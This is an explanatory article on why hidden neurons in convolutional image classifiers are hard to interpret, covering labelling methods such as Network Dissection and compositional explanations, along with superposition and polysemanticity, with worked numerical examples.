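# Hidden neurons in image networks: why they are hard to interpret, and how to weigh understandable features against predictive ones

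## What a hidden neuron is, and what it means to interpret one

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a decision, such as the name of the place in a photograph, through many simple arithmetic steps. Its hidden neurons produce the numbers between the pixels and the answer, and a modern image network has thousands of them. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers stand for and how they affect the decision. Someone who knew both could tell whether a network recognises bedrooms by the bed or by something incidental, like the style of estate agents' photographs. Some neurons are easy to describe, such as one that responds to snow or one that responds to airplanes. Many others are hard to describe, and the quantities that best predict what a network will do often have no name.

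### One photograph, from pixels to score

Scenes make a convenient example because they consist of objects that people can name. The example here is ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers of learned weights, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place ("bedroom", "ski resort", "bamboo forest"). *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used this combination to compare ways of explaining a classifier.

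A photograph of a bedroom enters the network as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides 64 filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of 147 weights, covering 7 × 7 pixels in 3 colours. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. After some rescaling, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative results with zero. The resulting grid of numbers for one filter is called a channel, and it shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

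Later layers do the same thing to channels instead of pixels. A filter near the end of ResNet-18 has 4,608 weights, covering 3 × 3 positions in all 512 channels of the layer before it. Combining channels this way can turn responses to edges and textures into a response to something like a headboard. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the whole sequence, in which the grids get coarser as the number of channels increases. Some of the shrinking comes from max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window. By the last convolutional layer, the photograph has become 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid.

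The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions, a step called global average pooling that goes back to *Network In Network* (2013). This leaves 512 numbers, one per channel. Together they are the embedding of the photograph, written h. One last layer turns the embedding into a score for each class:

f = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b

Each of the 365 classes has its own weights w and its own constant b, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used this simple final stage to look inside networks, since each weight shows how much one channel counts toward one class. They replaced the more complicated final layers of several older networks with average pooling. In most cases, classification performance dropped by only 1–2%.

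A neuron, or unit, is one channel of a convolutional layer or one coordinate of a fully connected layer (a layer in which every output depends on every input). Its activation is the number it outputs, either at one position or, after pooling, for the whole image. ReLU leaves no negative activations in this embedding, so the sign of a weight determines whether the neuron raises or lowers a class's score. But the predicted class depends only on differences between scores, so a neuron with the same positive weight for "bedroom" and "hotel room" raises both scores without helping to tell them apart.

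Everything after the chosen layer is the readout. In ResNet-18, the readout from h is that single weighted sum. But VGG-16, an older network that a lot of the research relies on, has three fully connected layers after its last convolution, so no single weight shows how much a neuron affects the output.

### Why the middle has no given meaning

People chose what the network's inputs and outputs mean. A pixel value is an amount of red, green or blue, and an output is the score of a named class. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), these clear meanings are arguably why so much interpretability work has focused on the input and output layers.

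Nobody assigns meanings to hidden neurons. During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly, in whichever direction reduces the error. The error depends only on the final scores. If those stay the same, so does the error, whether neuron 41 responds to lamps alone or to both lamps and the rims of car wheels.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out that the task specifies what the output units should do but not the hidden units, so the learning procedure has to determine what the hidden units represent. In one demonstration, they trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The input had a separate unit for each person and no information about how people were related. Six hidden units encoded the people.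 After training, one of these mostly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network also got right the four family facts that were left out of training.

Scene classifiers also develop readable units without being trained to do so. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported units that located particular objects in a network trained only on scene labels. The suggested explanation is that scenes consist of objects, so detecting beds helps identify bedrooms. A comparison in *Places* (2016) is consistent with this. Of two networks with the same architecture, the one trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, had more units for dogs' and people's heads, while the one trained on scenes had more for beds, chairs and buildings.

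But the textbook chapter *Learned Features* reports that 193 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained on ImageNet matched no human concept. The test drew on a list of more than a thousand concepts.

### Features, directions and concepts

Researchers can describe a hidden layer using directions other than its individual neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times neuron 41 plus 0.6 times neuron 200. A single neuron is the special case with only one non-zero weight. A basis is the set of directions chosen to describe the layer's activations. The neurons are one basis, and the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, are another. The learned directions of a dictionary are a third, which researchers use when they suspect superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has neurons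 by using overlapping directions.

The class scores give no reason to prefer any of these, because rotating the coordinates of h and w together leaves w · h unchanged. But ReLU singles out the neurons because it acts on each one separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a basis with this special status privileged. This makes neurons a reasonable place to look for meaning, but doesn't guarantee that they have any.

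A feature is any quantity that someone extracts from the embedding and offers as a unit of explanation. A concept is a property that people have a word for and can label in images, such as "bed" or "striped". Usage of both words varies. Barez and colleagues count any reusable piece of information as a concept, even if people have no word for it, and call something a feature only if it is causally relevant to what the model does. The looser sense of "feature" and the stricter sense of "concept" are useful because they leave open whether a given feature matters to the network and whether people can understand it, so experiments can test both.

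Even a good name for a feature leaves out detail. GoogLeNet, another image network, has several neurons for floppy ears. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes them as apparently differing in how droopy and how long the ears are, and in what surrounds them. "Floppy ear" is a fair name for each of these neurons, but it doesn't capture those differences.

### What fires a neuron, what it carries and what it does

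Suppose someone calls neuron 41 of the scene classifier "a lamp neuron". This could be a claim about what makes the neuron fire, what information it carries, or what the network does with it. People often confuse these three claims, which need different evidence.

To find out what makes a neuron fire, researchers typically run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. But a neuron can also carry information about things other than what makes it fire. One that fires at lamps also carries information about bedrooms, because lamps are often found there, and probably about hotels. Researchers usually test for such information with a probe, a simple classifier they train separately to predict a concept from the activations alone, and they call the concept decodable if the probe succeeds.

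Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give a very simple example of such a test. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier responded to airplanes, though "airplane" is not one of the 365 scene classes. A threshold on that one unit separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

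None of this establishes that the network uses the neuron. Testing that requires an intervention, for example ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero or to its average, leaving the other neurons in the layer alone, and measuring the change in the output. If the output changes, the network makes causal use of the neuron.

With the simple readout of ResNet-18, this takes one line of arithmetic. Say neuron 41 has an activation of 2.0 on the bedroom photograph, an average of 1.5 over all photographs, and a weight of 0.3 for "bedroom". Setting it to zero lowers the bedroom score by 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. Setting it to its average lowers the score by only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, because this counts only what the neuron adds beyond its average contribution. If the weight were zero, neither change would affect the score, even if the neuron fired reliably at bedrooms and a probe could accurately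 predict "bedroom" from its activation.

VGG-16 has a deeper readout, so finding out what a unit contributes takes an experiment. To test whether units that match objects reflect a "spurious correlation" or play a causal role, Bau and colleagues forced units to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network still told ski resorts from everything else. Removing four of 512 units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. They picked the units on training images and measured the damage on other images, so the drop is not just a product of the selection. This is good evidence that the network uses those units to recognize ski resorts, but weaker evidence that it uses them *as* detectors of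 snow or mountains, since zeroing a unit removes everything the unit responds to, including whatever its label leaves out.

Other work makes a similar distinction. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) separates explanations of representation (what information the network contains) from explanations of processing (why a given input led to a given output). In research on language models, the labelling instructions in *Circuit Insights* (2025) call for a description of both what triggers a neuron and what it does once triggered, and supply separate evidence for each. A common measure such as class selectivity, which is how much more a neuron responds to its top class than to the others, concerns only the information the neuron carries.

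### Predicting the world and predicting the model

"Predictive power" also has two meanings. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned.

Predicting a network's answers can be very different from predicting the correct ones. The VGG-16 of Bau and colleagues names the right scene for 53.3% of photographs, so a set of features that always reproduced its answer would predict the model perfectly but name the wrong scene nearly half the time. An explanation of a network needs to be accurate about the model, including its mistakes. If the network calls a hotel room a bedroom, a good explanation should lead people to expect "bedroom". This kind of accuracy is usually called fidelity, or faithfulness.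 Understandability is a separate property, which is how well people can say what a feature stands for and predict when it will be active.

It is easy to explain a network faithfully if nobody has to understand the explanation. Gilpin and colleagues observe that a perfectly complete explanation always exists, since one can write out all the network's parameters and operations. For a large ResNet, they put the number of operations at about ten billion per image. The bedroom classifier contains a more compact example. The weights w for "bedroom" define a direction in the embedding, and the activation along that direction, plus the constant b, equals the bedroom score. No feature could predict the score better. But the only way to say what this direction stands for is "whatever the network counts toward bedroom", which is what needed explaining.

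At the other extreme, anyone can follow an explanation of "bedroom" in terms of "bed" and "pillow", an example from Ramaswamy and colleagues. But it will mispredict the network's output wherever the score depends on the light, the texture of a wall, or something without a name. Gilpin and colleagues write that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret, and that the most interpretable ones often lack predictive power. How often, and by how much, is an empirical question. A network's most predictive features could in principle be beds and pillows, and the ski-resort units look like a step in that direction, but having features that people can read does not in itself lower a network's training error.

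## How a neuron is given a label, and where the label fails

Most attempts to interpret an image network start by labelling its neurons. A label such as "lamp" is normally a claim about what makes the neuron fire. Researchers can arrive at a label by looking at pictures that excite the neuron, comparing its activity with hand-labelled images, or having another AI model write a description. These methods use different evidence, so they are a useful check on each other, and they often disagree.

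### Pictures that excite the neuron

The simplest way to label a neuron is to rank a collection of images by how strongly they activate it and look at the top of the list. To rank the images, researchers reduce the neuron's grid of activations to one number per image, such as the mean or the maximum. They often also highlight the part of each image where the activation was highest. If the top 15 images all show lamps, researchers call the neuron "the lamp neuron".

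But 15 photographs of lamps have other things in common, perhaps bedside tables or warm light, and we can't tell from the list which of these the neuron responds to. The label also depends on which images were searched. In a set of indoor photographs, a neuron that responds to any bright spot on a dark background might have only lamps on its list.

Feature visualisation generates an image from scratch instead of taking one from the collection. It starts with random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and then changes the pixels to raise the activation. It repeats these last two steps many times. Researchers add constraints that make the result look more natural. The method is appealing because a bedside table should appear in the image only if it helps to activate the neuron.

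Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether these pictures explain how a network handles photographs. If the picture for a "cat" neuron captures what the network detects in cats, it should activate much the same neurons along the way as photographs of cats do. They checked this layer by layer, using the similarity between two photographs of the same class as the upper limit. Ordinary networks processed the synthetic images along largely different paths from natural ones. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything without changing how it treats photographs, and proved that feature visualisation can be guaranteed reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network.

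Each picture still shows something that raises the neuron's activation, and Geirhos and colleagues consider the pictures a useful tool. But a name like "lamp" is supposed to hold for photographs, and the pictures are weak evidence that it does.

### Scoring a neuron against labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels neurons using a score instead of having a person look at pictures. The team assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

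Their method treats each neuron as if it were trying to colour in one of these concepts. It sets a threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across the whole collection. It then enlarges the neuron's coarse grid to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. Call the marked pixels M and the pixels labelled with some concept L. The score is the intersection over union, the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

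IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose neuron 41 marks 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 3,000, and 600 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 600 = 3,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600 / 3,400, or about 0.18. The score is low even though 60% of the neuron's marked pixels are on lamps, because IoU also counts the 80% of lamp pixels that the neuron misses.

The neuron is named after the concept with the highest IoU, and Bau and colleagues count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04. If M and L are the same size, an overlap of 8% is enough, so a neuron can be labelled "lamp" even when more than nine-tenths of its strongest activity falls on other things. This low cut-off mattered little for the original purpose of comparing whole networks, because their ranking stayed stable when the cut-off changed. It matters much more when the label is read as a description of one neuron.

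Low scores are partly due to the threshold, though. A neuron that marks 0.5% of all pixels cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every marked pixel falls within the concept. The IoU therefore depends on both how well a concept fits and how much space it takes up.

### The best-matched neurons

Ramaswamy and colleagues list the ten neurons with the highest IoU in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18 scene classifier, and give a second score alongside each IoU. To compute it, they divide each image into the 49 regions of the neuron's grid, name each region after the most common object in it, and rank the regions by activation. A concept scores close to 100 if its regions consistently rank near the top, after adjusting for how common the concept is.

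| Neuron | Best label by overlap | IoU | Best label by ranking | Runner-up by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car (94.4) | saddle (94.0) |
| 193 | skyscraper | 0.206 | water tower (99.2) | skyscraper (96.8) |
| 445 | car | 0.201 | saddle (99.0) | car (96.1) |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | pool table (97.8) | table tennis (96.6) |
| 500 | sofa | 0.156 | sofa (94.2) | bed (93.0) |
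| 46 | house | 0.155 | house (96.1) | pavilion (94.8) |
| 341 | sea | 0.153 | sea (98.0) | lighthouse (93.0) |
| 43 | bed | 0.151 | bed (96.9) | pillow (96.8) |
| 484 | water | 0.150 | water (92.0) | sea (91.3) |
| 329 | pool table | 0.147 | pool table (97.6) | table tennis (97.0) |

The two scores agree on the best label for eight of the ten neurons, which is encouraging. But these are the ten best matches out of 512 neurons, and the best of them scores only 0.218. At that score, if M and L were the same size, about 36% of each would overlap the other.

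Neuron 445's best label is "car" by the overlap score and "saddle" by the ranking score, on the same network and the same kind of images. "Saddle" could hardly have won on overlap, because saddles take up so few pixels that most of what the neuron marks must fall outside them. The ranking score has no such bias against small objects. Perhaps the neuron responds to something about streets, where cars appear near the saddles of bicycles and motorbikes. Its third-best label by ranking, "teapot", with a score of 95.8, is harder to explain. Some of these scores may rest on very few examples, since a concept needed only 20 training images to be included.

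Near-ties are just as much of a problem. For neuron 43, "bed", "pillow" and "eiderdown" all score between 96 and 97, which is too close to show which of the three the neuron responds to. Someone would need to know that to tell whether the network would recognise a bedroom with a bare mattress.

### When the right word is not on the list

Network Dissection can only label a neuron with concepts in its vocabulary. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) says the method makes the strong assumption that a comprehensive set of concepts is available, with labelled images for each. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron matching an understandable concept missing from Broden will score badly. Sometimes the neuron gets the nearest available label instead. In a scene network they examined, the method gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that people had described as "horizontal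 lines", and "chequered" to one described as "windows".

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended the vocabulary by joining its words with AND, OR and NOT, which allows labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas by one concept, scores the results and keeps the best ten. On the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single words to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some improvement is expected, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose short ones.

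The longer labels do correct some mistakes. Network Dissection had labeled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-part formula, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was just the closest single word.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some things with no visible connection. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) attributed such mixed responses to superposition. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 28 had formulas whose words don't obviously belong together. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three things that all have vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so a person had to notice the connection.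 Otherwise the neuron would have looked polysemantic, so a count of polysemantic neurons also depends on the vocabulary.

Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds it, within the usual limits on length and form. When labels could overlap, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of the neurons they tested in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. But the optimal formulas scored only slightly higher, with an average IoU of 0.077 instead of 0.073 for the ResNet neurons where the two solutions differed. So quite different formulas can fit a neuron almost equally well, and the choice between them often depends on a few pixels.

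Some parts of a formula have no supporting evidence, and La Rosa and Gilpin call these parts unverified. For example, beam search gave one neuron the label "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room. The optimal algorithm instead returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not exclude that case.

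Other methods drop the fixed list and write labels in ordinary language. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. MILAN trains a small network to describe a neuron's most activating images. CLIP-Dissect finds suitable words using CLIP, a model that links images and text, so it needs no hand-labelled pixels. Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models. MAIA, an agent built on a language model, can generate or edit images while it works out a description. For example, it could remove the lamp from a photograph and see whether the neuron's activation falls.

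Free-text labels aren't limited to a fixed list of words, so a neuron can be labelled "vertical rails". But most methods that produce them still start from the images that activate the neuron most strongly.

### Below the top activations

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) asked how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from the images that activate it most. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and set one neuron at a time to zero. For every validation image, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, the measure of error used in training. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the most activating images.

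The top 15 images, the only ones MILAN uses, accounted for 0.258% of the average neuron's total effect. The top 100, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.522%. The top tenth of all images accounted for 31%, and the top half for only 77%. A top-15 image has about nine times the effect of the average image, but there are so few of them that nearly all of the total effect comes from other images.

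Setting the neurons to their average instead of zero might increase the top images' share of the effect, but it seems unlikely to raise that share from 0.258% to more than half.

A label based only on a neuron's highest activations can miss what the neuron responds to at lower ones. For example, the images that most strongly activate neuron 136 in the last block of the ResNet-50 show snow and skiing, while those that activate it less strongly show dog-like animals. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* likewise finds that labels based on extreme activations miss valuable information. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a related problem with Network Dissection and its successors, where changing the activation threshold changes the label.

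One remedy is to split the range of activations into five bands and find a formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng object that this can leave 15 concepts per neuron, interacting in complicated ways. They describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(snow) + …

Here P(dog) is the probability that the image shows a dog. If the weights are 2 for "dog" and 5 for "snow", a photograph that certainly shows a dog and no snow gets a predicted activation of 2, and a snowy slope without a dog gets 5. One label can therefore cover both weak and strong responses. The method fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the training images and keeps at most ten concepts. The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, another model that links images and text.

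Researchers can test a label in this form by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new images. On a ResNet-18 scene classifier, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.20 for Network Dissection, 0.16 for MILAN, 0.22 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for weighted sums that used SigLIP. The weighted sums are a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.44 still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a neuron's activation.

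Oikarinen and Weng also tried a harder test on the ResNet-50. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this changed the network's results. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the prediction did no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The weighted sums scored 0.073, and the older methods about 0.02 or less. So these descriptions tell people something about when a neuron fires, but the activations predicted from them are a poor substitute for the real ones.

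They suggest three possible reasons: the neurons have no simple description, the descriptions are not good enough, or the model that turns descriptions into predictions is not good enough. They believe the neurons themselves are a large part of the problem. That is plausible, but any of the three could produce a low score.

### Judging a label over the whole range

Researchers have often checked labels by showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the description fits. Network Dissection was first validated this way, and in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet raters accepted 71% of its labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this test shows whether the top images fit the label, but not whether other images that fit the label also activate the neuron. A neuron that responds to lamps would easily pass with the label "indoor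 scene", although most indoor scenes might not activate it.

They use the correlation between activation and label over all images instead:

ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀)

For image i, aᵢ is the neuron's activation and cᵢ indicates whether the labelled concept is present. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a and c over all N images. "Indoor scene" now scores poorly because every indoor photograph without a lamp lowers the correlation.

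Human checking is expensive. Having people check 50,000 images for a single label would cost about $600. Raters also make mistakes, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that a rater on Amazon's crowdworking site gets 23% of judgements wrong. If 100 out of 10,000 images contain a lamp, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 77 of them and wrongly mark about 2,300 others. To reduce both problems, they show raters mostly the images that most influence the correlation, correct for this selection afterwards, and combine several ratings of each image with an estimate from SigLIP. This cuts the cost by a factor of about 40.

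They then compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, a network with a different design. To make the comparison fair, they limited the weighted sums to a single concept. These labels still scored highest, probably because the method is the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Even the best correlations were only about 0.2. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely on large language models, did no better than simpler methods. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to uneven quality and to descriptions that fit the top images too closely. For example, a language model that sees 15 photographs of brass bedside lamps may well write "brass bedside lamp" even though the neuron responds to any lamp.

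The winning method's margin may be inflated, because the method chose its labels with SigLIP, which was also used in the ratings. This overlap is unlikely to explain the low scores, since if anything it should have raised the best one.

### Neurons that survive many tests

Some neurons' labels are accurate. The best-known example is a group of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). According to *Curve Detectors*, an article in the journal Distill, each neuron responds most to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. Brightness, texture and colour make little difference. Together the ten neurons cover all orientations.

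This is a much more specific claim than "its top images show curves". It predicts how the neuron will respond when a curve turns by a few degrees, or changes colour but keeps its shape. Each prediction could have failed separately. The claim covers weak activations as well as strong ones, because it includes the gradual decline in the neuron's response.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then rebuilt the procedure as an artificial neural network that people can follow. The weights show how a neuron's activation is calculated, so this check doesn't depend on which photographs were collected or which words were listed.

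Network Dissection would probably have underrated these curve detectors. Broden's labels cover categories such as objects, textures and colours, but not curves at a particular angle. The detectors also fire at about 10% of positions, so a threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% would discard 95% of that activity. A poor score from an automatic method therefore doesn't prove that a neuron has no clear meaning.

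How far the curve example extends is less certain. Curves are unusually easy to test because a researcher can draw one at any angle and in any colour. Nobody can vary "sofa" or "bedroom" as precisely, and the neurons near the end of a network, which affect its decision most directly, tend to respond to concepts like these. Even in the early layers of InceptionV1, the researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons they could not interpret, which seriously hindered tracing how the network's parts work together. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined those layers with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions. It found that at least some of the neurons that could not be interpreted individually help to represent interpretable features.

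## Why meaning is spread across many neurons

If some neurons make sense only in combination with others, individual neurons may be the wrong thing to label. A layer of 512 neurons has infinitely many directions, each a weighted combination of neurons, and a pattern the network uses could lie along any of them.

### Neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated individual neurons with those that most activated random weighted combinations of neurons. They tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single neuron. On this evidence, labelling individual neurons is no better justified than labelling random combinations of them.

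But they judged the lists by eye, and it is easy to find something that a handful of images share. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the comparison with labelled pixels. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and rotated the axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the neurons. Then they counted the concepts that had at least one detector, again using an IoU cut-off of 0.04. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

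The network could still use the rotated activations. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above on them, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining on the unrotated activations. So we can learn very little from a network's accuracy about whether its individual neurons are interpretable.

They also found a likely reason for the earlier result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a rotated axis looked very consistent, but the axis had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best neuron did.

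Neurons are therefore better than random directions, at least in this layer, but they may not be the best directions available. How good they are depends on details of training. For example, adding batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of concepts with a detector, while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

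### Three patterns in two neurons

A network may also have more patterns to represent than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it then gives the patterns overlapping directions. Two neurons and three patterns are enough to show how this works. Suppose the patterns are a lamp, a car wheel and snow, and they produce these activations:

- lamp: A = (1, 0)
- wheel: B = (0, 1)
- snow: C = (0.71, 0.71)

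Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for a lamp and 0.71 for snow, so it is polysemantic, even though each pattern has its own clear direction. If you ranked photographs by this neuron's activation, lamps would be at the top and snow further down. This is somewhat like the ResNet-50 neuron that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer detects snow. It multiplies both activations by 0.71 and adds the results, which gives 0.71 for a lamp alone and 1.01 for snow. If it then subtracts 0.85 and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, the neuron responds to snow but not to a lamp alone.

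| In the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Weighted sum | After subtracting 0.85 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| wheel | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| snow | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| lamp and wheel | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.57 |

The problem is in the last row, where a photograph with both a lamp and a wheel produces the activations (1, 1). These point in the same direction as snow, and the snow detector responds to them even more strongly than to real snow.

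How much this matters depends on how often lamps and wheels appear together. If each of the three patterns is in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, then a million photographs include about 10,000 with snow and only about 100 with a lamp and a wheel but no snow. About 1% of the detector's responses are then false alarms, which may be worth accepting in order to represent a third pattern. If each pattern were in half of all photographs, 20% of the responses would be false alarms.

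The patterns must be rare, and they must also rarely occur together. Beds and pillows may both be uncommon in a large collection of photographs, but they often appear together, so a network that gave them the directions A and B would wrongly detect snow in many bedrooms.

Patterns can overlap much less in larger layers. In the example, snow overlaps with each of the other patterns by 0.71, measured by the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.04. A layer of that size could hold thousands of directions with little interference between any two of them, as long as few are active at once.

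*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that networks use nonlinearities, such as ReLU, to deal with interference between overlapping directions, and that if representations were purely linear, it would be hard to see how the overlap could avoid hurting performance. But because of these nonlinearities, a direction may not fully describe a feature. A lamp with twice the usual activation, (2, 0), has the same direction as an ordinary lamp, but its weighted sum is 1.42, so the snow detector fires. More generally, scaling up a layer's activations can switch neurons in later layers on or off.

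### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also be polysemantic when there are no more patterns than neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent just two patterns, P = (0.8, 0.6) and Q = (−0.6, 0.8). These are the values before ReLU. Neuron 2 responds to both patterns. But two weighted sums separate them perfectly:

0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ is 1 for P and 0 for Q

−0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is 0 for P and 1 for Q

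Both sums stay correct when P and Q occur together, so the patterns don't interfere. The neurons look mixed only because the patterns' axes are turned about 37 degrees from the neurons' axes.

The distinction determines what would fix the problem. If the axes are merely rotated, we need to find the right rotation, which will give us at most as many directions as there are neurons. If two neurons represent lamps, wheels and snow, no rotation works, because two axes can't give each of three patterns its own axis. We would need more directions than neurons.

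The two cases look the same when we examine a single neuron. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes hidden neurons in fully connected layers that tend to respond to a variety of concepts. For one of them, the generated image kept coming out as a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the optimisation started. Either explanation could account for this polysemanticity.

The same limit applies to attempts to measure polysemanticity. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score neurons in the last two stages of a ResNet-50. For each neuron they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most and use CLIP to place patches with similar content close together. They sort the patches into between two and five clusters and compute three quantities:

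- S, how well separated the clusters are
- Q, how closely the clusters match the classes of the images
- D, how much better each cluster fits its best text description than its second best

They compare each quantity with what they would expect by chance, convert it to a number between 0 and 1 where 0.5 means chance level, and multiply the three results:

PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

A neuron at chance level on all three therefore scores 0.125. Neurons in the last stage scored substantially higher than neurons in the stage before it. Gupta and Kumar also replaced the patch of a photograph that most activated a neuron. Patches that matched one of the neuron's clusters raised its activation more than control patches did, which is good evidence that the clusters describe things that activate it.

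The index has some problems, though. The chance level for S comes from rotating the patch vectors at random, but S depends only on the distances between them, which rotation doesn't change. The comparison therefore can't show whether the clusters are better separated than they would be by chance. Also, Q can be high for a neuron that responds to two breeds of dog, since these are different classes, and D doesn't measure whether the clusters' descriptions differ. A high score means that a neuron's top patches probably fall into several groups that are easy to name, but the groups might be varieties of one thing.

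### Principal components

The simplest alternative to neurons is principal components. Each component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier components. If two neurons always have the same activation, each accounts for half of their combined variance, while a single component that weights them equally accounts for all of it.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared the two for every layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They measured what share of a layer's variance the top k directions explain:

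explained share = (variance along direction 1 + … + variance along direction k) / total variance

In fc1, the first fully connected layer, 42 components explain 80% of the variance. It takes 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons to explain the same share, even when the neurons with the highest variance are chosen.

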